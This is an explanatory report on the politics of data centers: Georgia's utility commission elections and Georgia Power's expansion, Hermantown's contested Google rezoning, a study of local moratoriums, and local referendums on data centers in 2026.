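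Most accounts of why people voted as they did come from those who campaigned. Hubbard told the Associated Press after the first election that the commissioners had been "rubber-stamping" Georgia Power's plans, according to PBS. Codi Norred, who leads an interfaith environmental group, told Swartz that the 2026 result showed "how much people care about data centers and rising power bills". Quantus Insights polled 815 likely voters in the summer of 2026 and headlined its findings "Georgia Voters Put Affordability First", but the poll found both commission races nearly tied, with 20% of voters undecided.

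Vote shares are a better test of how much of the result was a general swing to the Democrats. In 2026, the eight Democrats running for other state offices, from governor to agriculture commissioner, all won, with an average of 54.9% of the vote. Edwards did about half a point better than that average and Hubbard 1.5 points better. If voters had a special grievance against the utility commission, it moved very few who weren't already voting for Democrats. This comparison may understate the effect of bills and data centers, because those issues could have helped the whole ticket. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won the governorship, had campaigned for a statewide moratorium on data centers.

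The 2025 result is harder to attribute to party alone. Democrats did well across the country that night, but Hubbard's 26-point margin was much larger than the party's margins in the races for governor of New Jersey (about 14 points) and Virginia (about 15), both of which lean more Democratic than Georgia. He and Alicia Johnson carried 22 counties that had voted for Donald Trump a year earlier.

Turnout explains some of the difference. The commission seats were the only statewide races in 2025, and Atlanta, a Democratic city, was also electing a mayor. When Hubbard faced the same opponent a year later, more than two and a half times as many people voted, and his lead fell by half, to 13 points. Anger about bills probably contributed to the first victory, but low turnout made that anger look more widespread than it was.

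### The vote before the new members arrived

In the summer of 2025, Georgia Power had asked the commission to certify about 9,900 MW of new resources. Certification is the commission's finding that the utility needs a plant and may go ahead with it. According to Capitol Beat (2025), most of the request was for new gas turbines at three existing sites, along with batteries and some solar power.

The commission's staff doubted that the state would need so much. In November, they recommended approving only about a third of the request, according to *Georgia's Lame-Duck Utility Commission OKs Massive, Pricey Gas Buildout* (St. John, 2025, Canary Media). They would have allowed about 4,300 MW more if additional data centers signed definite contracts by March 2026. Their forecasts of demand growth through 2031 were 4,000 to 6,000 MW below the utility's, depending on how many proposed data centers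 materialized.

After the election, two environmental groups asked the commission to postpone its decision, partly so the new members could participate (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Instead, the staff reached a deal with Georgia Power in December that allowed the full amount. The commissioners, including both defeated members, approved it 5–0 on December 19, less than two weeks before the new members took office. Axios' *Debate heats up over Georgia Power's data center power plan* (2025) put the cost at more than $15 billion. Bobby Baker, a Republican former commissioner, thought financing and fuel could make it several times higher.

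NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers* objected that commissioners who would never face voters again had forced customers to pay for overestimated demand. The commissioners had the legal authority to decide. Plants also take years to build, so waiting would have delayed needed power if the forecast was right. But the forecast was the weakest part of the case for approval, because Georgia Power itself had lowered its projections of data center demand in the weeks before the vote.

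Waiting for the new members might not have changed the outcome, because Republicans would still have held three seats. In February 2026, environmental groups asked the commission to reconsider part of the expansion, according to Cobb County Courier's *Advocates ask regulators to reconsider Georgia Power expansion* (2026). Johnson and Hubbard could not get a majority to reconsider, and the groups went to court in March. But a delay would at least have let the two newly elected members question the plan before the commission approved it.

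### What the new majority can still change

Hubbard said that the commission "can't un-ring the bell of Plant Vogtle", whose costs are already in customers' bills (95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills*, 2026). The commission can try to reopen its approval of the plants certified in December 2025, but the possible savings shrink as the utility signs contracts and builds. For example, if the commission canceled a $1 billion plant after Georgia Power had spent $400 million on it, customers would avoid at most the remaining $600 million, minus any penalties owed to contractors, and might still have to pay for the $400 million already spent.

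| Commitment | What the new majority can do |
|---|---|
| Plant Vogtle | Little, since the reactors are running and their costs are in rates |
| The expansion approved in December 2025 | Try to reopen approvals, at a cost that rises with construction |
| Signed data center contracts | Enforce Georgia Power's promises and decide later how it recovers shared costs |
| Base rates | Set new ones in the 2028 case, to take effect in 2029 |
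| Fuel charges | Decide how much data centers should pay, after an investigation that began in July 2026 |
| Plants for the next decade | Approve, reduce or reject Georgia Power's proposals |

Georgia Power and its sister utility in Alabama are collecting bids for more generation. Swartz (2026) reported in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* that Southern's five-year spending plan could grow from $85 billion to $100 billion if the utilities build the plants themselves. The Democrats should keep their majority through the 2028 rate case, because Republicans hold both seats up for election that year.

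Hubbard plans to begin with an "affordability docket", a series of hearings on why bills are high and how to reduce them. Kristin Phillips, who studies the commission at Emory University, expects its decisions to change immediately but household bills to change more slowly (Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time*, 2026). Base rates are frozen, so someone who voted for a lower bill in November 2025 may have to wait more than three years for new base rates.

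### The OpenAI contract

The commission's oversight of data centers changed while Democrats were still in the minority, as Georgia Power's agreement to supply OpenAI shows. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a $20 billion campus near Savannah that would need up to 3,200 MW, about as much as three of Vogtle's reactors produce. Under the 2025 rules, the commission's staff reviews contracts with customers of at least 100 MW and can object if the terms don't protect existing customers. The staff had never objected to one. In August, its utilities director, Tom Bond, told the commissioners that the staff would object to the OpenAI contract unless Georgia Power made changes, according to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026). At the same meeting, Alicia Johnson called for scrutiny in proportion to the project's size.

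Georgia Power then promised not to charge other customers for lost revenue if OpenAI or another data center ended its contract early. It also promised that its next rate adjustment would put $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the average residential bill, up from an earlier promise of $8.50. Kann and Swartz (2026) reported in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that the staff approved the contract about an hour before its deadline.

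"Downward pressure" means bills will be $15 lower than they otherwise would have been. If other costs would have raised a bill by $40, it could still rise by $25 without breaking the promise. Customers can't see what they would have paid without the $15 reduction, so they have to trust a calculation. Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch said the agreement was "full of 'ifs'" that could let costs reach other ratepayers later.

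The promise about early exits is more concrete, and resembles the condition Michigan's commission imposed on DTE. The election may have helped to secure it, since Johnson was asking questions in public and the vote three months later would decide control of the commission. The staff was also reviewing a contract of unprecedented size, which might have been reason enough to seek the promise. The public could check little of the result. Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, reported that the published contract was heavily redacted and left out energy prices and construction costs.

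### Are elected regulators more responsive?

About ten states elect their utility commissioners. In most others, including Wisconsin and Michigan, the governor appoints them.

*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, offers a theory of why it matters whether regulators are elected. Voters choose a governor based on many issues, such as schools, taxes and crime. Few of them decide based on electric rates, but utilities care intensely about rates, so a governor can appoint commissioners who favor the industry and lose few votes. Electing the commission separates rates from the other issues, which gives parties a reason to nominate candidates who favor consumers. Besley and Coate compared regulation across US states over several decades and found that elected commissions were more pro-consumer.

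Lower rates can come with lower bond ratings, which make it more expensive for utilities to borrow for new plants. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found in 1995 that utilities with elected regulators tended to have lower ratings. States that elect commissioners also differ from other states in many ways, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of elections.

Georgia fits the theory best in 2025, when voters had no other statewide race to consider. A year later, the commission races were on the same ballot as those for governor and US Senate, and the results followed party lines closely. The rate freeze also came a few months before the 2025 election, which suggests that the incumbents were responding to the coming vote, though they still lost. The six increases came while the lawsuit had suspended elections, when the commissioners couldn't be voted out and had little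 reason to be more responsive than appointed regulators.

In other states, whether commissioners are elected or appointed has mattered less than the theory implies. Wisconsin's appointed commissioners rewrote a data center tariff largely as consumer advocates wanted, while Louisiana's elected ones approved gas plants for Meta's data center without waiting for a judge's recommendation. Louisiana commissioner Foster Campbell was arguably responsive too, but to his district, which wanted jobs, rather than to ratepayers across the state.

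Utilities and their opponents also spend money on commission elections. Arizona elects its five commissioners statewide, as Georgia does. In 2019, the parent company of Arizona's largest electric utility acknowledged giving $10.7 million to political groups during the 2014 campaign, in which Republicans it favored won seats on the commission that sets the utility's rates. In Georgia, outside spending exceeded $5 million in 2026. Pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million supporting Tolbert, who lost, and climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates.

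### What the voters told the commission

A ballot records which candidate a voter chose, but not why. Suppose one person votes for Edwards to get a lower bill, another to stop new gas plants, and a third to keep data centers out of Georgia. All three votes count the same, but the policies that follow may satisfy only the first voter. Hubbard says data centers can benefit the state if they cover their "incremental costs", the extra costs of serving them. That would protect other customers from paying more, but a company as rich as OpenAI could cover those costs and build as much as it liked.

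People gave reasons at the commission's meetings. Some speakers condemned the commissioners, and officials removed a few speakers from the room. The election gave these complaints political force, but the winners and the utility could still interpret them as they chose. Brionté McCorkle, whose group campaigned for the Democrats, said voters were worried about bills, data centers and climate change. Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, acknowledged the concern about affordability and said the company's rate freezes and the benefits of growth gave it "a strong platform to stand on" with the new commissioners.

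Neither side's account of the vote included a view about AI itself. The campaigns disputed who should pay for the electricity and whether it should come from gas. No candidate for the commission offered to decide what OpenAI could do with 3,200 MW of computing, even if a voter feared how the company might use it. Bottoms's proposed moratorium comes closer to addressing that fear because it would at least slow construction, but it would have to pass a state Senate that Republicans still control.

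## Zoning in Hermantown and the spread of local moratoriums

Georgia's voters could replace their utility regulators, but a town, city or county usually decides whether a data center may be built, and it can refuse. Hermantown, a Minnesota city of about 10,000 people next to Duluth, has dealt with plans for a 1.7-million-square-foot Google campus for two years. Its council rezoned the land in October 2025 and granted the last major local approvals on October 30, 2026, while three lawsuits were pending. Over the same period, hundreds of other local governments adopted moratoriums or other restrictions on data centers.

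### Project Loon

City officials knew about the data center roughly a year before residents did. On September 18, 2024, the city administrator emailed two colleagues about a "Data Center next to MN Power substation" under the subject line "project loon". In October, a manager at the developer confirmed to city and state officials that the project was "a data center use". A week later, the city's economic development director told the regional sanitary district that the city was under a non-disclosure agreement about the project and that the district would have to sign one too. The emails come from exhibits to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Complaint* (2025), which opened the first lawsuit against the project.

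Minnesota requires an environmental review before a city can approve a development this large. In May 2025, Hermantown chose a type of review that covers the likely development of an area instead of a single proposal. Any later project that fits the review's assumptions is exempt from further study. Hermantown assumed 1.8 million square feet of "light industrial development". According to the complaint, the city never mentioned a data center in the review, even after the environmental group MCEA asked it to. The state's pollution agency also told the city that the review had too little detail to evaluate the development's effects.

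The review estimated that the site would use 36,360 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 4 MW. According to *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* (Anderson, 2026), the data center would need at least 700 MW, about 170 times as much. MCEA's objection to the water estimate is weaker. The group argued that 50,000 gallons a day was too low because a medium-sized data center can use 300,000, but Google later said that Hermantown's climate suits air cooling, which needs much less water.

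Anderson, MCEA's supervising attorney, describes reviews like Hermantown's in Lakeville and North Mankato, where city documents also pointed to data centers that the reviews didn't mention.

### How a rezoning works

The site lies in a rural residential part of the city, where the old zoning did not allow a data center. A rezoning in Minnesota usually goes through these steps:

1. The landowner or developer applies for a different zoning district. The city normally has 60 days to answer, which it can extend, and a missed deadline counts as approval.
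2. City planners write a staff report. They compare the request with the comprehensive plan, the city's long-range guide to what belongs where, and recommend an answer.
3. The city publishes a notice in a newspaper at least ten days before the hearing. State law requires letters to nearby owners only if the rezoning covers five acres or less, though a city may send them anyway.
4. The planning commission, usually a panel of appointed residents, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation.
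5. The elected council votes.
6. The city sets conditions, such as limits on noise and height, mainly in later permits and in a development agreement with the company.
7. The applicant or affected residents can sue. A judge then asks whether the city followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its decision, not whether the project is a good idea.

The Hermantown dispute began with the city's comprehensive plan. Jonathan Thornton, who lives about a mile from the proposed data center site, sat on a committee helping to write the 2045 version. He said the committee's meetings stopped abruptly in the summer of 2024 and that officials changed the plan soon afterward to allow a data center there, according to MPR News' *Citizens' group files lawsuit to block Google's proposed Hermantown data center* (2026). The plan already supported the rezoning when the council considered it.

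Nearly 300 people came to the council meeting on October 20, 2025, which lasted more than five hours. Residents knew by then that the project was a data center, but not whose it was. The council voted 4–0 to rezone more than 200 acres.

### Which objections can support a refusal

A city council has the most freedom when it decides on a rezoning, because courts treat that decision as legislative. In *Honn v. City of Coon Rapids* (1981), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that judges should uphold the council's choice unless it has no rational basis related to public health, safety, morals or general welfare. Once the land is zoned for the project and the developer needs only a permit, the council must base its decision on the standards in its ordinance and the evidence in the record. Minnesota courts don't accept neighborhood opposition alone as a reason to deny a permit.

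| Objection | Can it support a refusal? |
|---|---|
| Noise from fans and generators | Yes, especially with measurements or modeling |
| Traffic, building height, lack of water or sewer capacity | Yes |
| Conflict with the comprehensive plan | Yes, but the council can amend the plan first |
| Unfinished environmental review | Yes; the city can't lawfully approve the project until the review is complete |
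| Lower property values | Sometimes, with evidence such as appraisals |
| Higher electric bills | Rarely, because the utility commission sets rates |
| Secrecy, or dislike of the company | No, although closed meetings may break a separate law |
| Jobs lost to AI, or danger from future models | No |

If a council cited noise and the comprehensive plan, a judge would probably uphold the refusal, even if some members had voted mainly because they were worried about AI. Councilmember John Geissler described the limits accurately when he said after the final vote in Hermantown, "What we've done tonight is not about AI."

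Local governments can also use their zoning authority to approve data centers. In a data center lawsuit in Illinois, lawyers for Sangamon County told the judge that the county could "value economic development more than the potential for a little bit of pollution" (Raju (2026), in *Judge weighs data center lawsuit's future*). The judge dismissed the lawsuit before trial on November 6, 2026, citing the county board's authority over zoning, public health and building safety (Raju (2026), in *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*).

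Judges have been stricter about environmental reviews. In June 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals found that the city of Faribault had broken state law by not adequately studying a data center's air pollution, noise, greenhouse gas emissions and cumulative effects, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy. The project's side responded that the review had to use some estimates and ranges because the design was preliminary, according to MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026).

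In Pine Island, where Google plans another data center, a judge blocked construction in May 2026, weeks before it was due to begin. Anderson explains that a lawsuit by itself doesn't stop work. To get a court order that does, opponents must show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. They may also have to post a bond, which can be large, though in Pine Island it was only $2,000. The parties have since settled, and the project is on hold for a more thorough review overseen by the state's pollution agency. The opponents won this delay by challenging the city's study of a data center's effects, without persuading the council that the project was a bad idea.

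### From the rezoning to the final vote

Within a day of rezoning the land, Hermantown postponed two permits because opponents had petitioned for more environmental review (MPR News, *After contentious zoning approval, Hermantown now delays controversial data center's permits*, 2025). MCEA and a residents' group, Stop the Hermantown Data Center, sued two weeks later. On March 3, 2026, more than four months after the rezoning, Google revealed that it was behind the project (MPR News, *Tech giant Google is behind controversial data center proposal in Hermantown*, 2026).

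The city then announced that it would update the environmental review, which it expected to take about seven months, and the plaintiffs agreed to pause their lawsuit. This was a substantial victory for them because the new review could cover an actual data center. But the rezoning stayed in force during the update.

In April, the residents' group filed a second lawsuit, this time over the zoning. The group claims that the city improperly changed the comprehensive plan and broke Minnesota's open meeting law by closing three meetings while officials worked with the developer. It also accuses the city of spot zoning, according to FOX 9's *Data center lawsuit*. Spot zoning means zoning one property in a way that benefits its owner and doesn't fit the surrounding area. Courts usually find it on small parcels, so the claim may be harder to prove for 200 acres. City officials don't comment on pending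 litigation.

Relations between the city and the project's opponents got worse over the summer. Recordings leaked in which senior officials mocked the opponents, and Google began holding its own meetings with residents (MPR News' *Google launches a charm offensive in 2 Minnesota towns* (2026)). On October 26, protesters chanted outside the council chambers for two hours, and the council postponed its vote and canceled the next evening's meeting.

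The council limited attendance at its October 30 meeting to 85 people, closed the overflow room, and let others watch online and comment by email. MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026) describes four hours of public comment, mostly against the project, followed by about an hour of council discussion. Shortly before midnight, the council unanimously approved a development agreement, a special use permit, and a decommissioning plan for the site.

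Google had made several concessions by then. It dropped a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks, agreed to monitor nearby private wells, and signed a $210 million decommissioning agreement in case the project is unfinished or abandoned. It also reduced the number of buildings from four to three and their maximum height from 50 feet to 33. But the planned size of each building grew from about five football fields in April to more than six by October. On these rough figures, the total footprint shrank by no more than a tenth.

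Dave Lislegard, who directs the labor and industry group Jobs for Minnesotans, responded to the concessions by thanking the council and Google for listening. Richard Hilton, an opponent, told the council that with the same concessions it had changed "as little as possible to legally say that you listened". Public pressure changed the project's terms considerably, especially for taxpayers, but the council had decided a year earlier to allow a data center on the land.

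Four days after the final vote, Emma Richtman and Candi Mock, who both opposed the data center, won seats on the council. Together they received 64% of the vote in a four-way race, according to MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026). Some of their supporters cared more about how the city had handled the project than about the data center itself. Leann Fahlsing, a lifelong resident, said she wasn't sure whether she supported the data center, but she opposed "the idea that a lot of this happened underground".

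The new members will take office after the city has signed the development agreement. A council can't cancel such a contract just because its membership has changed, so the opponents' best chance is now in court. Besides the cases about the environmental review and the zoning, there is a third lawsuit over who owns the land.

### The developers' case for confidentiality and property rights

The energy and climate publication Heatmap notes that technology companies have long worked in private to protect trade secrets from competitors. A company also has reason to hide its name while it buys land, since owners may ask for a higher price if they know the buyer is Google. Many potential projects are also abandoned. In North Mankato, two companies considered a site and neither went ahead. Announcing every inquiry could start a bitter local dispute over a building that no company ends up proposing.

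A legal argument also supports keeping the company's name out of the decision. Zoning regulates how people use land, not who uses it, so a council should be able to judge a data center's noise and traffic without knowing who will run it.

These are decent reasons to keep the name confidential for a while, but they don't explain why Hermantown described a 700 MW data center as light industry. The city could have studied a large data center openly without naming Google. Monticello, another Minnesota city, did roughly this. The developer there said openly that it wanted to build a data center, although MCEA sued there too because the review left out specifics such as energy use.

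An NDA can also prevent elected officials from answering their constituents' questions. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, residents wanted to know whether a proposed rezoning was for Amazon, but one of the county commissioners had signed an NDA. An activist then posted a video saying that Amazon was probably involved, based on emails he claimed to have obtained through public records requests. NDAs generally can't override public records laws, so the information may come out anyway, in a way that makes both the company and the officials look worse. Lack of transparency is consistently among the top five objections to data centers in Heatmap's data. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition acknowledged that the industry has no standard for community relations, though he said developers commonly hold public meetings and share information about water use.

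The property-rights argument is more persuasive once a developer has permits. Landowners don't have a right to a rezoning, but a company that has received its permits and begun to build usually has a vested right to finish under the existing rules. Some states protect developers as soon as they file a complete application. Without this protection, a council could approve a project, let the company spend $500 million on it, and then change its mind.

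The views voiced at a hearing are also an imperfect guide to public opinion. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend have disproportionate influence on land-use decisions. In Hermantown, the council election suggests that the people at the hearings spoke for many others, but a council voting on a rezoning a year before an election doesn't have that evidence.

### 603 restrictions in 445 counties

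County, city and township governments in 445 counties adopted 603 moratoriums and other restrictions on data centers between 2017 and October 2026, according to Miklian's study of 2,191 projects. They adopted 534 in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 in earlier years. Most of the restrictions were still in force in October 2026, but 19 had expired and local governments had rescinded six.

The numbers are approximate. The list's compilers flagged 234 of the 603 entries for further checking. They searched systematically only from May to July 2026, so they may have missed older restrictions that attracted little attention. Still, better record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

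More than half of the counties that adopted restrictions, 256 of 445, had no recorded data center project. Counties with a recorded project were more likely to have adopted a restriction (27%, compared with 10% of the others), but counties without one outnumber them by more than three to one. Miklian thinks officials in the counties without projects were preparing for proposals they expected or wanted to discourage. A council can also copy rules from elsewhere, so acting early takes little work.

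Counties where a developer announced a project were most likely to adopt a first restriction soon after the announcement. In an ordinary month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. In the month of an announcement and the five months after it, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, or about 18 more counties per 1,000. It then fell to less than half a percentage point above normal. The pattern is clear, but it rests on only 33 first restrictions in those six months and 21 over roughly the next year and a half.

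Some councils seem to have learned from each other. Iowa Public Radio reported in July 2026 that Linn County had paused new data center applications, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, did the same. Waterloo residents had asked for a pause after finding out that the city had promised a developer tax breaks and was willing to sell it a site for $1.

Miklian's abstract overstates the evidence that this kind of spread is a strong effect between neighboring counties. For neighbors where the same opposition group was active, the estimated increase in the monthly rate was 5.76 points, but this was based on only five adoptions, with a 95% interval from −1.22 to 12.73. In the body of the paper, Miklian calls this test inconclusive.

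### Do early restrictions stop construction?

In the study, 898 projects had known announcement dates, and 110 of them were in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, construction had started on 18 of those 110 projects (16%) and on 370 of the other 788 (47%).

Much of this difference comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so these had at most ten months to break ground, far less than projects announced in 2023. A project announced in August 2026 would probably not have started by October even without restrictions. Miklian therefore compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for their size. The gap then falls from about 31 percentage points to 7.89, with a 95% interval from −16.75 to +1.99, so the restrictions may have prevented a substantial amount of construction or none.

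The order of events also makes it harder to claim that restrictions stopped projects. Developers canceled twenty-four of the restricted projects. They canceled ten before the local government acted and six in the same month it acted. Only eight cancellations clearly came after the restriction.

Miklian also matches projects to restrictions by county, although a city's ordinance applies only inside the city. A project in one township can therefore count as restricted because of a rule in another.

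The paper's introduction and abstract claim more than these results support. The introduction says restrictions in the first six months are more effective at halting construction than later ones. But the main regression compares projects under early restrictions with all other projects, both those restricted later and those never restricted, so it can't show that early restrictions work better than later ones. The abstract also suggests that local news coverage leads to more successful resistance. Coverage did make it easier to find out about a project, but restrictions followed about as often in counties without documented coverage (10 of 82) as in counties with it (11 of 82).

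Unexpectedly, construction had started on 17 of the 71 projects for which the sources recorded protests or other opposition before the restriction, but on only one of the 39 for which they recorded none. After adjustment, the difference was 18.81 percentage points, with an interval that excludes zero. Local opposition is unlikely to have helped developers build. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against, but by then the project may be too far along for a moratorium to cover it.

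### Why a moratorium often spares the project that provoked it

Suppose a company applies for a permit on March 1, and residents learn about it from a notice on March 10. They fill the next council meeting, and on March 31 the council adopts a six-month moratorium on new applications. The moratorium stops later applications, but this company's project can still go ahead because it applied before the moratorium was adopted.

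The city council of Birmingham, Alabama, also voted unanimously on March 3, 2026, to pause new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more for 180 days. Two projects already in permitting, an expansion by DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by the cloud company Nebius, could continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, paused applications for data centers and battery storage but exempted another Nebius project that it was already reviewing. Miklian's comparison nevertheless counts the Independence project as restricted because its county adopted a restriction soon after the announcement. Removing the project changes the adjusted gap only slightly, to 8.76 points.

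Councils write these exemptions partly to avoid lawsuits. In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A general, temporary pause is therefore fairly safe. Stopping a company that has already applied is riskier, because the company may have a vested right to build and can argue that the council changed the rules just to defeat its project.

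A moratorium may still help residents who can't stop the first project, because it gives the council time to write rules on noise, water or distance from homes before the next company arrives. Monticello's council adopted a data center ordinance in April 2026, and the developer will have to meet its requirements before receiving permits. Miklian did not follow developers to their next sites, so the study can't show how often a local pause moves a project to another county.

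### How states overrule local governments

Local governments have only the powers their states give them, so a legislature can take away the power to refuse a data center. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". Miklian counts 438 state bills on data centers, most active in 2025 or 2026, though many deal with other matters such as taxes and electricity.

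Older state laws can limit local refusals too. Michigan doesn't allow a township to exclude a land use completely if there is a demonstrated need for it, and the developers who sued Saline Township accused it of excluding data centers in this way. Pennsylvania's courts require each municipality to allow every lawful use somewhere within its borders. In these states, a council takes less legal risk in refusing a particular site if its zoning permits data centers elsewhere.

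The best argument for preemption is that the benefits and burdens of a data center fall on different people. A state may gain investment and tax revenue from a project while the neighbors get the noise, so every town has a reason to refuse even if the state as a whole would be better off. Refusals can also push projects toward places where residents have less time or money to fight. Opponents can reply that a state loses useful information when it removes local hearings, because neighbors know more about local wells and roads than a state agency does.

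Losing zoning power also weakens the bargaining position of a town that is willing to accept a data center. Google reduced the height of its planned buildings, agreed to monitor wells and dropped its tax request in the weeks before a Hermantown council vote, which the council could still have refused to hold. A West Virginia council has much less to bargain with once the state has certified the project.

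## Referendums on data centers

In some places, residents who disagree with their council about a data center can force a public vote by collecting signatures. The country's first such referendum took place in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage is building its campus for Oracle and OpenAI, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Voters decided 47 local questions about data centers in 2026 through November 3 and favored limits on all but one, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The questions were about land, power and tax breaks, not how companies should develop AI.

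### Port Washington's vote on tax incentives

Port Washington's council approved an agreement with Vantage in August 2025 for four buildings on 670 acres, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* (2026). The council also created a tax incremental district, or TID, for the campus. In a TID, a city pays for roads, pipes or incentives for a new development and recovers the money from the extra property tax the development brings in. For example, if a data center raises a site's value from $10 million to $1 billion and the local tax rate is 1.5%, the schools, county and city keep sharing the $150,000 a year that the site already produced. The tax on the other $990 million, nearly $15 million a year, goes toward the project's costs until the city has recovered them. Port Washington's district will last 20 years, according to the Daily Reporter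 (2026).

Opponents wanted voters to decide on such deals. Under Wisconsin's direct legislation law, a petition with enough signatures requires a council to either adopt a proposed ordinance word for word or put it on the ballot. Residents filed their petition in November 2025, and the council put the ordinance on the ballot. According to the ballot question, the ordinance would "bar the City from creating or approving a Tax Incremental District" with a base value or project costs above $10 million, unless the district had first been "approved by the majority of electors in a general or special election". The City of Port Washington's *Certification of the Board of Canvassers* (2026) records 2,710 votes in favor and 1,371 against. The ordinance won in eight of the nine wards and tied 2–2 in the other.

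The words "data center" did not appear in the question, and the rule covers other projects while missing some data centers. The city would need a referendum to spend $12 million through a TID on streets and sewers for new apartments. But the council could still rezone land for a data center by an ordinary vote, without a referendum, if the company did not ask for a TID.

The ordinance covers only districts created after it takes effect, so it does not apply to the existing campus. Its preamble, printed in the City of Port Washington's *Notice of Referendum* (2026), describes very large districts as "currently under consideration". But by election day the campus already had its district, and crews had been building for months, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters handily pass referendum giving them a voice*. Projects already under review have similarly been exempt from local moratoriums.

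### The lawsuit over the ordinance

The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and several trade groups sued in January 2026 to keep the question off the ballot. In *Proposed ballot measure would cripple job opportunity*, the association called the measure "devastating for economic development in Port Washington".

Their legal case relied on a 2003 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that set four limits on direct legislation. A petition must propose a law, not an administrative act, and it can't repeal an existing ordinance, exceed the council's powers, or change a procedure set by state law. The business groups argued that this ordinance broke the last two limits, because state law assigns decisions about TIDs to the council and a joint review board. They also complained that the ordinance applied to districts needing a "large capital expenditure" without defining the term.

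Although it was a defendant, the City of Port Washington said in its *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* (2026) that it and its clerk "largely agree with the concerns outlined in the Complaint", but that a council has no authority to judge whether a petition is valid. It also admitted the claim that the ballot question failed to explain the ordinance's effects. This left the defense mainly to Great Lakes Neighbors United, a local nonprofit that joined the case.

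Judge Adam Gerol refused to stop the vote in February, saying "People have a right to vote" (Ziehm, *Judge refuses to block Port TIF referendum*). He dismissed the case on October 19, so the ordinance stands unless a higher court overturns it (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). Christine Le Jeune of Great Lakes Neighbors United welcomed the ruling but regretted that "citizens had to raise thousands of dollars to go to court".

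The business groups' practical objection is so far stronger than their legal one. TIDs already require public notices, hearings and a review, and developers of housing and small factories, as well as data centers, may prefer another city if they also have to win an election. But the existing process approved the campus's district despite strong local opposition, which is why residents wanted another check.

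They had less success against the campus itself. In September a judge dismissed a separate suit over its tax district (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*). Another judge ruled that the city had failed to respond properly to a neighbor's request for records about the data center and awarded the neighbor damages, Gaul reported in December (2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*). That ruling came more than a year after the council approved the project.

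### A permanent ban and a council election

Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near downtown Los Angeles, voted on June 2, 2026, to ban data centers altogether. The measure passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, with 88% in favor, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. It amends the city's general plan, and only another popular vote can reverse it.

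The dispute began with a proposal for a data center of about 50 megawatts, which would have paid the city roughly $5 million a year in taxes, or a little over $80 per resident. The developer withdrew the proposal. By then the council had turned against data centers too, and it voted unanimously to put the measure on the ballot. Supporters of the measure said a ban would protect air, drinking water and public health, and prevent possible increases in electricity and water rates. A 50-megawatt site is small compared with the campuses companies are building to train frontier models, but the ban applies to those as well.

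In Festus, Missouri, voters instead removed every council incumbent on the ballot in the same week as Port Washington's referendum, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center, according to *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026). As in Hermantown, electing new council members doesn't automatically undo what the old ones approved.

### Forty-one measures or forty-two questions

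The largest set of votes took place during the midterm elections on November 3. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 local measures in ten states that "would place restrictions on the construction of data centers". Ballotpedia also counted 41 measures, but its list shows that only 28 proposed such restrictions. The other 13 would have permitted data centers or expressed support for them. Voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 of the other measures.

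The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments, including data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). This was a limited win for the industry, because voters were not deciding whether to approve a data center.

Miklian counts 42 questions in 39 jurisdictions and eight states, with no industry wins. Ballotpedia's list is close to Miklian's when its measures are sorted into Miklian's categories.

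| Outcome | Ballotpedia | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a binding restriction | 25 | 26 |
| Voters rejected a binding permission or project arrangement | 6 | 6 |
| Voters approved an advisory question against data centers | 2 | 3 |
| Voters rejected an advisory question in favor of data centers | 7 | 7 |
| Voters rejected a restriction (Harwood) | 1 | Not counted |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

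Miklian includes only "data-center-specific" questions, which would exclude Harwood's measure because it covered industrial development more generally. Excluding Harwood also removes North Dakota, which leaves nine states. The ninth is probably Wisconsin. Its only November measure, in Janesville, required voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. A developer had proposed a data center there, but the rule also applies to other projects.

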